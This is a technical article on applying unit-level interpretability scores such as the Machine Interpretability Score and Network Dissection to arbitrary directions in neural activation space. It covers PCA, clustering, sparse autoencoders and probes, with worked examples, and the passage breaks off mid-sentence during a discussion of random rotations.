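# Applying unit-level interpretability scores to arbitrary directions in neural activation space

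## Units, directions and where directions come from

An interpretability score measures how well one can predict the responses of part of a neural network, usually a single neuron, from examples, labels or a written explanation. Either human participants or a second model standing in for them makes the predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these scores to compare neurons, layers and whole networks. Most of the scores need only the neuron's responses to a set of inputs, so they can also be applied to any other quantity that gives one number per input. The obvious candidates are directions in the network's activation space.

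### A layer as a space

When a network processes an input, each layer produces one number per neuron. For a layer of $N$ neurons, these numbers are the coordinates of a point $x$ in an $N$-dimensional vector space, called the layer's activation space. Convolutional networks, which process images, have channels instead of neurons. A channel applies one filter at every position of the image, and researchers usually average its responses over positions to get a single number. A unit is either a neuron or an averaged channel. Each unit is one coordinate axis, and the axes together form the neuron basis.

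A direction is any vector $u$ in the same space, and an input's response along it is the inner product

$$u \cdot x = u_1x_1 + u_2x_2 + \dots + u_Nx_N .$$

A unit is the special case where one entry of $u$ is one and the rest are zero. The activation profile of a unit or direction is the set of its responses over a whole dataset, and its top examples are the inputs with the strongest responses.

Directions in activation space can be interpretable even when the individual neurons are not. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, illustrate this with images of horses, cars and cats in a plane whose axes are the activations of two neurons. In a version with invented numbers, cats lie near the point (4, 4), cars near (4, 0) and horses near (0, 4). The first neuron responds equally to cats and cars, and the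 second equally to cats and horses, so each neuron's top examples mix two categories. Along the direction (1, 1), cats give 8 while cars and horses give 4, so the top examples are all cats. The direction (1, −1) gives 4 for cars, 0 for cats and −4 for horses, so its top examples are cars. The direction (−1, 1) reverses the signs, so its top examples are horses.

### Why researchers began with units

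The habit of studying cells one at a time comes from neuroscience. Klindt and colleagues trace it to Cajal's single neuron doctrine and to Barlow, who applied the doctrine to perception. In the 1950s physiologists found cells that fired reliably at dots on a contrasting background or at lines of a particular orientation. These findings led to a model of vision in which early cells detect simple features and later cells combine them into whole objects, and this model later inspired convolutional networks. Central to it was the receptive field, the specific feature of the world that activates a neuron and so defines its function. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* credits the search for receptive fields with a huge growth in knowledge of the early visual cortex, but also describes its difficulties. Cells in the motor cortex, for instance, turned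 out to follow both the trajectory of a movement and the force in the muscles. Such findings led to the rival population doctrine, which *Ramping dynamics and theta oscillations reflect dissociable signatures during rule-guided human behavior* summarises as the view that the activity of the population, not the single cell, is the essential unit of computation in the brain.

Units were also convenient to study in artificial networks. The architecture supplies them, so researchers don't have to fit anything. They can run a dataset through the network, sort the images by a unit's response and look at the highest-ranked ones.

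*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) distinguishes layers in which the axes are special from layers in which they are not. The axes are not special in word embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent words. If any invertible linear transformation is applied to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model computes the same function on different axes. A layer that passes each neuron's value separately through a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, does not allow this change of axes. Such a layer has a privileged basis, and training has some incentive to align features with its axes, though other incentives may outweigh it.

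### Polysemantic units and superposition

Individual units often respond to several unrelated things, in which case they are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. They also found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A one-line description of what such a unit detects will be wrong about much of its activity. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report the same finding for biological neurons and treat it as the reason the field moved from neurons to other ways of dividing up a layer.

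The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It holds that a layer represents more features than it has units, each along its own direction, and that only a few features are present in any one input. Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\, d_i , \qquad m > N ,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $a_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present, $b$ is a constant offset, and most of the $a_i(x)$ are zero for any given $x$. What counts as a feature is harder to pin down. Elhage and colleagues settle on a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular.

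A space of $N$ dimensions has room for only $N$ mutually orthogonal vectors, but the number of *almost* orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $N$. Storing features along almost orthogonal directions causes interference, since a feature that is present also produces a faint response along its neighbours' directions. The interference is small if features are rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

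Polysemantic units do not prove superposition, though, as a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. It has a single neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four mutually exclusive, equally common features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the best achievable loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Training will therefore favor the polysemantic neuron, even though the example involves no superposition.

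In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) work out when to expect each arrangement. They study an idealised network that learns to classify inputs generated from hidden variables, with labels that depend on those variables through a certain number of dimensions. If the layer has at least that many units, the part of the optimal representation that matters for the labels is linear in the hidden variables, so directions are the right thing to look for. The neurons themselves line up with single variables under stricter conditions: exactly as many units as variables, non-negative activations and a preference for small activations. In simulations over ten random seeds, this alignment appeared only when the outputs were non-negative and the variables were both sparse and non-negative. If the labels depend on a compressed mixture of many sparse variables, the units mix the variables too,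 but a sparse dictionary can still recover them provided that the mixture keeps different sparse combinations distinguishable. With too few units, the optimal representation is in general nonlinear, and no choice of directions recovers the variables. The proofs concern the best possible solution to a stylised task, so which case applies to a given layer of a real network has to be determined empirically.

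### Where directions come from

Using directions other than the unit axes requires a rule for choosing $u$. The choice of rule matters because some methods already optimise something close to what an interpretability score measures.

Random vectors are not chosen to optimise anything, so their scores show what to expect without any search. Drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution makes every orientation equally likely. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) took directions from the weight matrices of attention heads in Pythia 125M, a small language model, and scored them by the coherence of the words each one picked out. Most did no better than directions from randomly generated matrices, and only a minority in a long tail stood out.

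Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the unit-length direction along which the responses vary most. Each later direction captures the most remaining variance while staying at right angles to the earlier ones. Equivalently, the first $k$ directions reconstruct the centred activations with the smallest squared error possible for any $k$ directions. PCA does not favour directions that represent a single concept over directions that mix several, and because its directions are orthogonal, it cannot recover the crowded, non-orthogonal arrangements that superposition predicts. Independent component analysis, a related method, instead searches for directions whose responses are statistically independent.

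Non-negative matrix factorisation suits layers whose activations are never negative. It stacks the activation vectors into a matrix $X$ and approximates $X$ by a product $AD$ of two matrices without negative entries, usually by minimising the squared error. The rows of $D$ are the directions. Because no entries are negative, $AD$ approximates each activation vector by a sum of parts that cannot cancel. Sharkey and colleagues point out that dimensionality reduction methods, including this one and PCA, cannot identify more directions than the space has dimensions.

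Cluster centres do not have that limit. K-means sorts the activation vectors into $K$ groups so that each vector lies as close as possible to the centre of its group, and each centre then serves as a direction. The direction therefore points towards a group of inputs that produce similar activations in the layer. Klindt and colleagues measured closeness by the angle between vectors and tried 128, 256 and 512 clusters in a layer of 256 units.

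Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) go after the superposition formula itself. An SAE is a small network with two layers, an encoder and a decoder. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, they compute

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, a(x) + b_d ,$$

and training minimises the squared error between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations in $a(x)$. The penalty pushes most of them to zero. Each element of $a(x)$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied had 512 neurons, and they trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from it. A latent's activation is not simply the response along its decoder direction: the encoder has weights of its own, and the bias and the ReLU act as a threshold.

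SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few active latents, in the hope that the latents will also be interpretable, each responding to one coherent concept. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes automated scoring as a direct measure of whether they do. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that sparsity remains a good proxy for interpretability under strong optimisation. They also point out that SAEs fail to capture part of the activations. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Scores computed on the latents do not account for what the reconstruction misses.

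To train a probe, a researcher first chooses a concept and labels inputs as having it or not. The researcher then trains a linear classifier on the activations to minimise its error in predicting the labels, and the classifier's weight vector is the direction. A simpler method, which Elhage and colleagues mention, takes the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" as a gender direction. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations in the activations rather than causal variables.

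### From scoring units to scoring directions

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). The MIS tests whether a new strongly activating image resembles a unit's top examples, using a model of image similarity instead of human participants. They computed it for more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. The main study covers only channels and neurons, with a small appendix on SAE latents, but they write in the conclusion that the measure also works for "arbitrary directions in activation space". A year earlier, Klindt and colleagues had scored cluster centres and other directions with a simpler index.

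The MIS can be computed for any direction, since it needs only a ranking of images and any direction provides one. It is less clear whether the score means the same thing for other directions as it does for units. Zimmermann and colleagues validated the MIS against human judgements of units, found a correlation of 0.80, and used the same kind of data to set its one free parameter. The top examples for a cluster centre or a probe may resemble one another in ways that the units' examples did not, so the MIS's agreement with human judgements needs to be tested separately for such directions.

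Even if an interpretability score is valid for directions, it is unclear what it shows about the network when a set of directions scores higher than the units of the same layer. The network may represent its features along those directions, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But K-means would find groups of similar images in any layer that keeps similar images close together, whether or not later layers use the grouping, and a probe can score well because people labelled its training data well.

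## How a direction is scored as if it were a unit

The calculation for scoring a direction as if it were a unit is short, but several choices in it determine whether the score can be compared with a unit's.

### From activations to a score

Write $f(x)$ for the vector of activations that an image $x$ produces in a layer, and $f_u(x) = u \cdot f(x)$ for the response along a direction $u$. For the coordinate vector $e_i$, this is just the activation of neuron $i$. Units and other directions therefore go through the same steps, which Klindt and colleagues set out for image models:

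1. Run every image in a dataset through the network and record $f(x)$. In a convolutional layer, average each channel over image positions first.
2. Choose $u$ and compute $f_u(x)$ for every image.
3. Sort the images by $f_u(x)$.
4. Take examples from the top of the ranking and, if the score uses them, from the bottom.
5. Compute the score from these examples.

Scores differ in how much of the ranking they use. Klindt and colleagues' index is the average similarity among the top five images, so the bottom of the ranking doesn't affect it. The MIS uses both ends, following an experiment with human participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). Each participant saw nine reference images from the top of a unit's ranking, nine from the bottom and two new images, and had to pick the new image that activated the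 unit more strongly. To prepare 20 tasks for one unit, the experimenters set aside the 180 highest-ranked images as possible references and used the next 20 as new images, one per task. They divided the 180 into nine groups of 20 by activation and drew one reference from each group for each task, which kept the range of activations the same across tasks. They repeated this procedure at the bottom of the ranking.

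A score from 20 tasks therefore depends on 400 of the roughly one million photos in ImageNet, the collection they come from. Two directions get the same score if their rankings have the same images at both ends, in the same order, however differently they rank the others.

### A worked example

The table gives the responses of two hypothetical neurons to two pictures of cars and two of cats, and the responses to the same pictures along two directions of length one.

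| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 3.1 | 0 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Car B | 2.9 | 0 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Cat A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.24 | 0 |
| Cat B | 3.0 | 2.9 | 4.17 | 0.07 |

If the top two images are used as examples, those for neuron 1 are car A and one of the two cats, since the cats tie for second place. A viewer would struggle to say what the neuron detects. Along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, cat A gives $(3.0 + 3.0)/\sqrt{2} = 4.24$ and cat B gives 4.17, well ahead of the cars. Along $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the second neuron's activation is subtracted, so the two cars rank highest. The top two images along each direction show the same kind of object, so a score based on image similarity would rate both directions above neuron 1.

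Neuron 2, however, already ranks both cats first, so the top of the ranking for the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds nothing to what the neuron basis shows. The whole advantage of the two directions over the two neurons comes from the cars, which an average over each set would hide. The two directions are at right angles, so they are the neuron axes rotated by 45 degrees, and they improve on the neurons here without any superposition.

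### Scale, offset and sign

Multiplying $u$ by a positive number multiplies every response by that number and does not change their order, so the length of a direction does not affect any score that depends only on the ranking. This helps with probes, whose length is often arbitrary. If a classifier can separate its training data perfectly and nothing penalises large weights, training makes the weights grow without limit. For this reason, *Probing the Probes* (2025) keeps only the direction $v/\lVert v \rVert$ of each weight vector $v$.

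Adding a constant to every response, such as a probe's bias, does not change the order either, nor does applying any strictly increasing function to the responses. Scores that compare predicted with actual response values can depend on more than the order. Multiplying the responses by a positive constant or adding a constant does not change the correlation between predicted and actual values, but applying a function that compresses large responses can.

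Centring the activations, which means subtracting each unit's mean, is harmless once $u$ is fixed. If $m$ is the vector of means, then

$$u \cdot (f(x) - m) = u \cdot f(x) - u \cdot m ,$$

and the last term is the same for every image. Centring does matter when a method is still choosing $u$, or when it compares activation vectors by angle. In the worked example, the vectors for car A and cat A are 45 degrees apart. The means of the two neurons are 3.0 and 1.475, and after centring the same two vectors are about 176 degrees apart. K-means with an angular measure of closeness could return quite different clusters from the two versions.

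Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation changes the ranking even for a fixed $u$, because it gives more weight to units that vary little. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.07 for neuron 1 and 1.48 for neuron 2. On the raw activations, the direction $(2, 1)$ ranks both cats first. After centring and division by the standard deviations, the same direction gives 1.83 for car A, 1.03 for cat A, 0.97 for cat B and −3.83 for car B, so the top two are now a car and a cat. Klindt and colleagues standardised neurons this way before adding pairs of them to see which sums were more interpretable than the individual neurons. In the original activation space, each sum is a direction whose two entries are the reciprocals of the neurons' standard deviations.

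Whitening also removes correlations between units. It replaces $f(x)$ with $W(f(x) - m)$ for some matrix $W$, so a direction $u$ in the whitened space corresponds to $W^{\top}u$ in the original one. Applying $u$ itself to raw activations therefore scores a different direction.

Reversing the sign of $u$ turns the ranking upside down, but what that does to the score depends on the score. For each task, the MIS depends on the quantity

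$$D = \big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)\big],$$

where $E^+$ and $E^-$ are the examples from the top and bottom, $q^+$ and $q^-$ are new images from the same two ends, and $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity of an image to a set. A larger $D$ gives a higher score. Reversing $u$ swaps plus and minus everywhere, and after the swap the four terms add up to the same $D$. The MIS of $u$ and of $-u$ are therefore identical on the same tasks. The index from Klindt and colleagues generally gives them different values, because it uses only the top five images. With an index of this kind, a study that scores both signs and keeps the higher value allows each direction two attempts where a unit gets one.

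### Before or after the nonlinearity

Recording a single neuron's value before or after the ReLU makes little difference to its top examples, since the ReLU preserves the order of positive values. For a direction that combines several neurons, the choice can reverse the order of the examples. Take $u = (1, 1)$ and two images whose values before the ReLU are $(3, -5)$ and $(1, 1)$. Their responses are −2 and 2, so the second image ranks higher. After the ReLU, the values are $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and the responses are 3 and 2, so the first image ranks higher, and $u$ therefore represents a different direction in each space.

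The ReLU also collapses whole regions of the space onto lower-dimensional ones, as Klindt and colleagues point out. Any input for which only one neuron has a positive value ends up exactly on that neuron's axis. Inputs are not concentrated on the axes in this way before the ReLU, so a comparison of units with other directions can give different results before and after it, even though the neurons' own top examples are the same.

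### Averaging over image positions

Convolutional layers raise the further problem of order, since one can average over positions and then project or do the reverse. For a plain projection the order is immaterial. If $f^{(p)}(x)$ is the activation vector at position $p$ and there are $P$ positions, then

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} u \cdot f^{(p)}(x) = u \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} f^{(p)}(x)\Big),$$

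because a projection is linear. One can save the channel averages once and score any number of directions from them.

Projecting onto a direction before or after the other steps can give different results if the pipeline contains a maximum or a ReLU. For example, in a layer with two channels and two positions, suppose image A has activations $(3, 0)$ at one position and $(0, 3)$ at the other, while image B has $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 0)$. Along $u = (1, 1)$, averaging over positions gives 3 for A and 2 for B in either order. With a maximum over positions, projecting first gives 3 for A and 4 for B, so B ranks higher. Taking each channel's maximum first gives 6 for A and 4 for B, because A's two channel peaks are added even though they occur at different positions.

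For directions with negative entries, applying a ReLU before averaging over positions can give a different result from applying it after. Along $(1, -1)$, image A gives 3 and −3 at its two positions, which average to 0. If a ReLU is applied at each position first, the average is 1.5. Sparse autoencoders contain a ReLU, so a latent computed at every position and then averaged is not the same as a latent computed from the averaged activations.

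Many probes are defined on a layer's full activations rather than on its channel averages. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the concept activation vector, a probe direction that separates images of a concept, such as striped textures, from random images. The method flattens a convolutional layer of width $w$, height $h$ and $c$ channels into a single vector of $w \times h \times c$ numbers. A layer with 512 channels on a 14 by 14 grid therefore has 100,352 coordinates, compared with 512 for the averaged units. A flattened probe still gives one number per image, so it can go through the same scoring procedure. But it can weight the same channel differently at different positions, and *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept activation vectors can depend on where in the image the concept appears. If such a probe outscores the units, the advantage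 may come from positional information that averaging removes.

### One end or two

A neuron's activation after a ReLU cannot fall below zero. Its least activating images are those for which it outputs zero, and if these make up half the dataset, the choice of bottom examples among them is arbitrary. A projection onto a direction can be negative, and its lowest values come from images that strongly activate the units with negative weights. Descriptions of the scoring task reflect both cases. Zimmermann and colleagues refer to weakly activating images in the MIS paper, while the earlier human study describes the bottom images as "highly negatively activating", and Klindt and colleagues define the negative references as the top images after the sign of the response is reversed.

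The difference affects the MIS because $D$ rises when the bottom examples resemble each other. Suppose two images of the same thing have a similarity of 0.7 and two unrelated images 0.3. A neuron whose top images all show cars and whose bottom images are a random assortment gets $D = (0.7 - 0.3) - (0.3 - 0.3) = 0.4$. A direction with cars at the top and horses at the bottom gets $D = (0.7 - 0.3) - (0.3 - 0.7) = 0.8$, twice as much, although its top examples are no more coherent than the neuron's. Part of any advantage that such a direction has over neurons may therefore come from the similarity among its bottom examples.

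Some directions have only one end in this sense. If the activations and the entries of $u$ are never negative, the response cannot fall below zero, and a low response again means that something is absent. This is true of directions from non-negative matrix factorisation and of the cluster centres that K-means finds among uncentred activations after a ReLU. Random vectors, principal components beyond the first and probe weights nearly always mix positive and negative entries. Ranking these methods by MIS would therefore compare one-ended responses with two-ended ones.

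The units in the human data also differ in whether their activations can be negative. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel drew them mostly from convolution and normalisation layers and from the outputs of skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Convolution and normalisation outputs can be positive or negative, as projections can. In GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, the units came from the ends of the network's blocks, after a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The simplest way to make a comparison fair is to score units and directions where both can be negative. If that isn't possible, the bottom examples for every direction can be drawn from images with a response close to zero.

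### Cluster centres and latents

A cluster centre is a point, and there are two natural ways to turn it into a response. One can project activations onto it like any other direction, or one can measure how close they are to it. Klindt and colleagues define the response along a direction as a projection, but when they tested how sensitive cluster centres are to small changes, they ranked images by $-\lVert f(x) - v \rVert$, the negative distance to a centre $v$ that they had scaled to length one. Expanding the square shows how the two rules are related:

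$$-\lVert f(x) - v \rVert^2 = 2\,v \cdot f(x) - \lVert f(x) \rVert^2 - \lVert v \rVert^2 .$$

The distance rule favours images with large projections but also penalises those with large activations overall. It gives the same ranking as the projection if all activation vectors have the same length, but the rankings differ in the worked example. The closest image to $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is car B, at a distance of 2.30, and the cats are farthest away, at 3.17 and 3.24, although they have by far the largest projections. The distance rule would do better with the cats' unscaled centre, $(3.0, 2.95)$, because scaling it to length one moved it away from the cat images.

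Scoring a direction is more ambiguous for sparse autoencoders, because each latent $j$ has both encoder weights $w_j$ and a decoder direction $d_j$. "The score of the latent's direction" could refer to a ranking of inputs by the latent's activation $a_j(x)$, by $w_j \cdot f(x)$ or by $d_j \cdot f(x)$.

Among images that activate the latent, $a_j(x)$ and $w_j \cdot f(x)$ give the same order because they differ only by a constant. All other images tie at zero under $a_j(x)$, but $w_j \cdot f(x)$ still ranks them. A sparse latent is zero on most images, so its bottom examples under $a_j(x)$ are arbitrary, as they are for a ReLU neuron. If a latent fires on fewer than 200 images, the top end of the 20 tasks described above would also have to include images where its activation is zero.

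Ranking images by a feature's decoder direction can give an entirely different order from ranking them by its encoder weights. For example, if two features have the non-orthogonal directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the encoder needs $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$, which is orthogonal to $d_2$, to recover the strength of feature 1 without interference from feature 2. An image with only feature 1, at strength 2, has activations $(2, 0)$, and an image with only feature 2, at strength 4, has $(2.4, 3.2)$. The encoder weights correctly give 2 and 0, but the decoder direction gives 2 and 2.4, so the image without feature 1 ranks first. Superposition predicts that the dictionary's directions overlap, and the more they overlap, the more other features contaminate a decoder ranking.

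In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) fit a probe to the projection $d_j \cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation vector at the last token of a prompt. They treat the latent's thresholded activation $a_j(x)$ at each token as a separate quantity. They steer by adding a multiple of $d_j$ to the activations, and ablate by subtracting $d_j$ multiplied by the latent's actual activation at each position. A latent that never fires on the last token can have a nonzero projection there, even though ablating it changes nothing at that token. If researchers choose a latent because its top examples under $a_j(x)$ are coherent, and then steer with $d_j$, they can't tell from the score which inputs already produce activations that point along $d_j$.

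### A probe's weights and a concept's pattern

Probes have the same duality in a less visible form. A probe's weight vector gives the best combination of units for detecting a concept. It need not point in the direction in which the activations move when the concept is present. Neuroscientists met this problem when they read classifier weights as maps of the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, illustrate it with two recording channels. The first contains a signal $s$ plus a strong disturbance $d$, such as a heartbeat, and the second contains only the disturbance:

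$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d .$$

The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$, and recovers $s$ exactly. The weights have equal magnitude, although the second channel contains no signal. When $s$ increases, the data move along $(1, 0)$. Haufe and colleagues call the weights an extraction filter and the direction in which the data move an activation pattern.

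To get from a filter to a pattern, one multiplies by the covariance of the data. For a single weight vector $w$ and its output $\hat{s} = w \cdot x$, the pattern is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^{\top} \Sigma_x w} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. With several outputs at once the formula becomes $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$, the form in which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses it to find the brain areas that contributed to a speech decoder. The denominator only sets the length, and *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* drops it and writes $a = \Sigma_X w$.

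A second case from Haufe and colleagues can be checked by hand. Two classes have means $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so only the first channel differs between them, and within each class the covariance is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(3, 0)^{\top}$, which works out as $(1, 2)$. The channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the one that has it, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second helps to cancel it from the first. If the classes are equally common, the distance between their means adds 2.25 to the variance of the first channel. The pattern is then

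$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which lies entirely along the first channel, as it should.

The filter is a better direction to score than the pattern because it ranks inputs better, even though the pattern is the direction that belongs to the concept. In this case, responses along the filter $(1, 2)$ correlate with the class at 0.92, and responses along the pattern $(1, 0)$ at 0.83. In the heartbeat example, the pattern's response is $s + d$, so its top examples could be mostly moments with a strong heartbeat.

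In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in image classifiers. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset. They then obtained each concept's true direction by comparing activations for the same image with and without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and on all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights were. But the weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. For a yes-or-no label, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average activations.

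Pahde and colleagues also show that a probe's weights depend on the units of measurement. If the coordinate that carries the concept becomes a thousand times larger, a weight a thousandth as large has the same effect, and the weight vector turns towards the other coordinates. Without a penalty on the weights, the classifier's outputs can stay the same. Two probes can therefore rank images identically, and get the same interpretability score, even though only one looks aligned with a neuron. In their experiments, scaling the activations before training brought the weights closer to the true directions, but the pattern was closer still.

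Patterns are less reliable when the labels are correlated with something else. If most images with a timestamp also show melanomas, the difference between the group averages contains some of the melanoma direction. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the result as a mixture of the two concepts. The usual precaution is to compute the vector from images of a single class.

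The weight vector is better suited to comparison with units, because a unit's axis $e_i$ is also a filter that picks out one number from the activation vector. The corresponding pattern is the $i$-th column of the covariance matrix divided by that unit's variance, and it includes every other unit whose activity is correlated with that unit's. The formula applies equally to random vectors and principal components. A filter and its pattern point the same way only when the filter is an eigenvector of $\Sigma_x$, as principal components are. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder weights act as filters and the decoder directions act as patterns, which is why the decoder in the two-feature example described the features correctly but ranked the images wrongly.

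### What a study needs to report

For a direction's score to be comparable with a unit's, readers need the following details about both:

- The layer, and whether the activations come from before or after the nonlinearity.
- How the study combined image positions or tokens, and whether it did so before or after any ReLU or maximum.
- Any centring, standardisation or whitening, and whether the study converted the direction back to the original activation space before scoring it.
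- The formula for the response: a projection, a distance to a centre, or a latent's activation with its threshold.
- For a latent, whether the ranking uses encoder or decoder weights, and for a probe, whether it uses weights or the pattern, along with the images and labels behind it.
- The sign of each direction, and whether the study scored both signs and kept the better one.
- The number of examples from each end, the rule for choosing the bottom ones and the treatment of ties at zero.
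- Which units and directions the study left out. Zimmermann and colleagues exclude units with constant activations from the MIS, and a fair comparison would apply the same rule to latents that never fire.
- Whether the images used to find the directions are also the images used to score them.

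## Comparing neurons with random and rotated axes

Researchers compared single units with random directions before anyone had a score for either. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the practice of inferring what a unit detects from its top examples. For a layer with activations $\phi(x)$, this practice means looking at the images that satisfy, or nearly satisfy,

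$$x' = \underset{x \in I}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle ,$$

where $I$ is a set of images held out of training and $e_i$ is the axis of unit $i$. They replaced $e_i$ with a random vector $v$ and looked at the top images again. They did this for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for AlexNet, an early convolutional network that classifies photographs. The held-out images were the MNIST test set and the ImageNet validation set.

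The rows of images looked equally coherent for units and random directions. The captions describe one unit as sensitive to a "lower round stroke" and one random direction as sensitive to a "lower left loop". Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole contains the semantic information.

They judged the rows by eye, without a score or independent raters. One would also expect random directions to produce coherent rows on MNIST, because a network that classifies digits well maps images of the same digit to nearby points. The images at the far end of almost any projection therefore tend to come from a few digits. Top examples alone may fail to distinguish units from random directions, even if the two differ over the rest of the dataset.

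### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) introduced a score that uses the whole dataset. It treats each unit as a detector that marks regions of an image, and measures how well those regions overlap with regions labelled as a particular concept. The labels come from Broden, which merges several existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts: colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

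The algorithm has six steps:

1. Run every image through the network and keep the response of unit $k$ at every position, without averaging. This gives an activation map for each image.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image by interpolation, and mark the pixels where it reaches $T_k$. Call the marked region $M_k(x)$.
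4. For each concept $c$, with labelled region $L_c(x)$, compute the intersection over union across the dataset:
$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|} .$$
5. Call the unit a detector for $c$ if this value exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest value.
6. Count the different concepts that the layer's units detect. This is the layer's number of unique detectors.

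The sums in step 4 include only images that have at least one label in the same category as $c$, because not every source dataset has labels for every category.

The IoU cutoff of 0.04 is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it when about 8% of each lies inside the other. The threshold in step 2 also limits which concepts can pass. If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers a larger fraction $p$, the IoU cannot exceed $0.005/p$. The unit therefore can't count as a detector for any concept that covers more than an eighth of the pixels, however precisely it responds.

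Bau and colleagues had paid raters check the labels. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the unit's most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of these patches. Among units that people had already found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of descriptions written by people. The raters judged only units, so the check does not show that the score agrees with human judgement equally well for other directions.

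### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues used the score to test a claim that Szegedy and colleagues had based on visual inspection. If interpretable concepts appear along most directions, changing the basis should change which concepts a layer's axes detect but not how many. If training instead aligns concepts with individual units, changing the basis should reduce the number of concepts detected.

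Network Dissection tested the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes in Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs. It then replaced the activations $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is a random orthogonal matrix drawn so that every rotation of the 256-dimensional space is equally likely. The rows of $Q$ are random unit vectors at right angles to one another, so the new representation also has 256 axes, each of which mixes all of the original units. Steps 1 to 6 apply to these axes without change.

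To see what happens between the two bases, they used fractional powers $Q^{\alpha}$. A rotation in many dimensions turns the space within a set of mutually perpendicular planes, through its own angle in each. In a plane with angle $\theta$, the fractional power is

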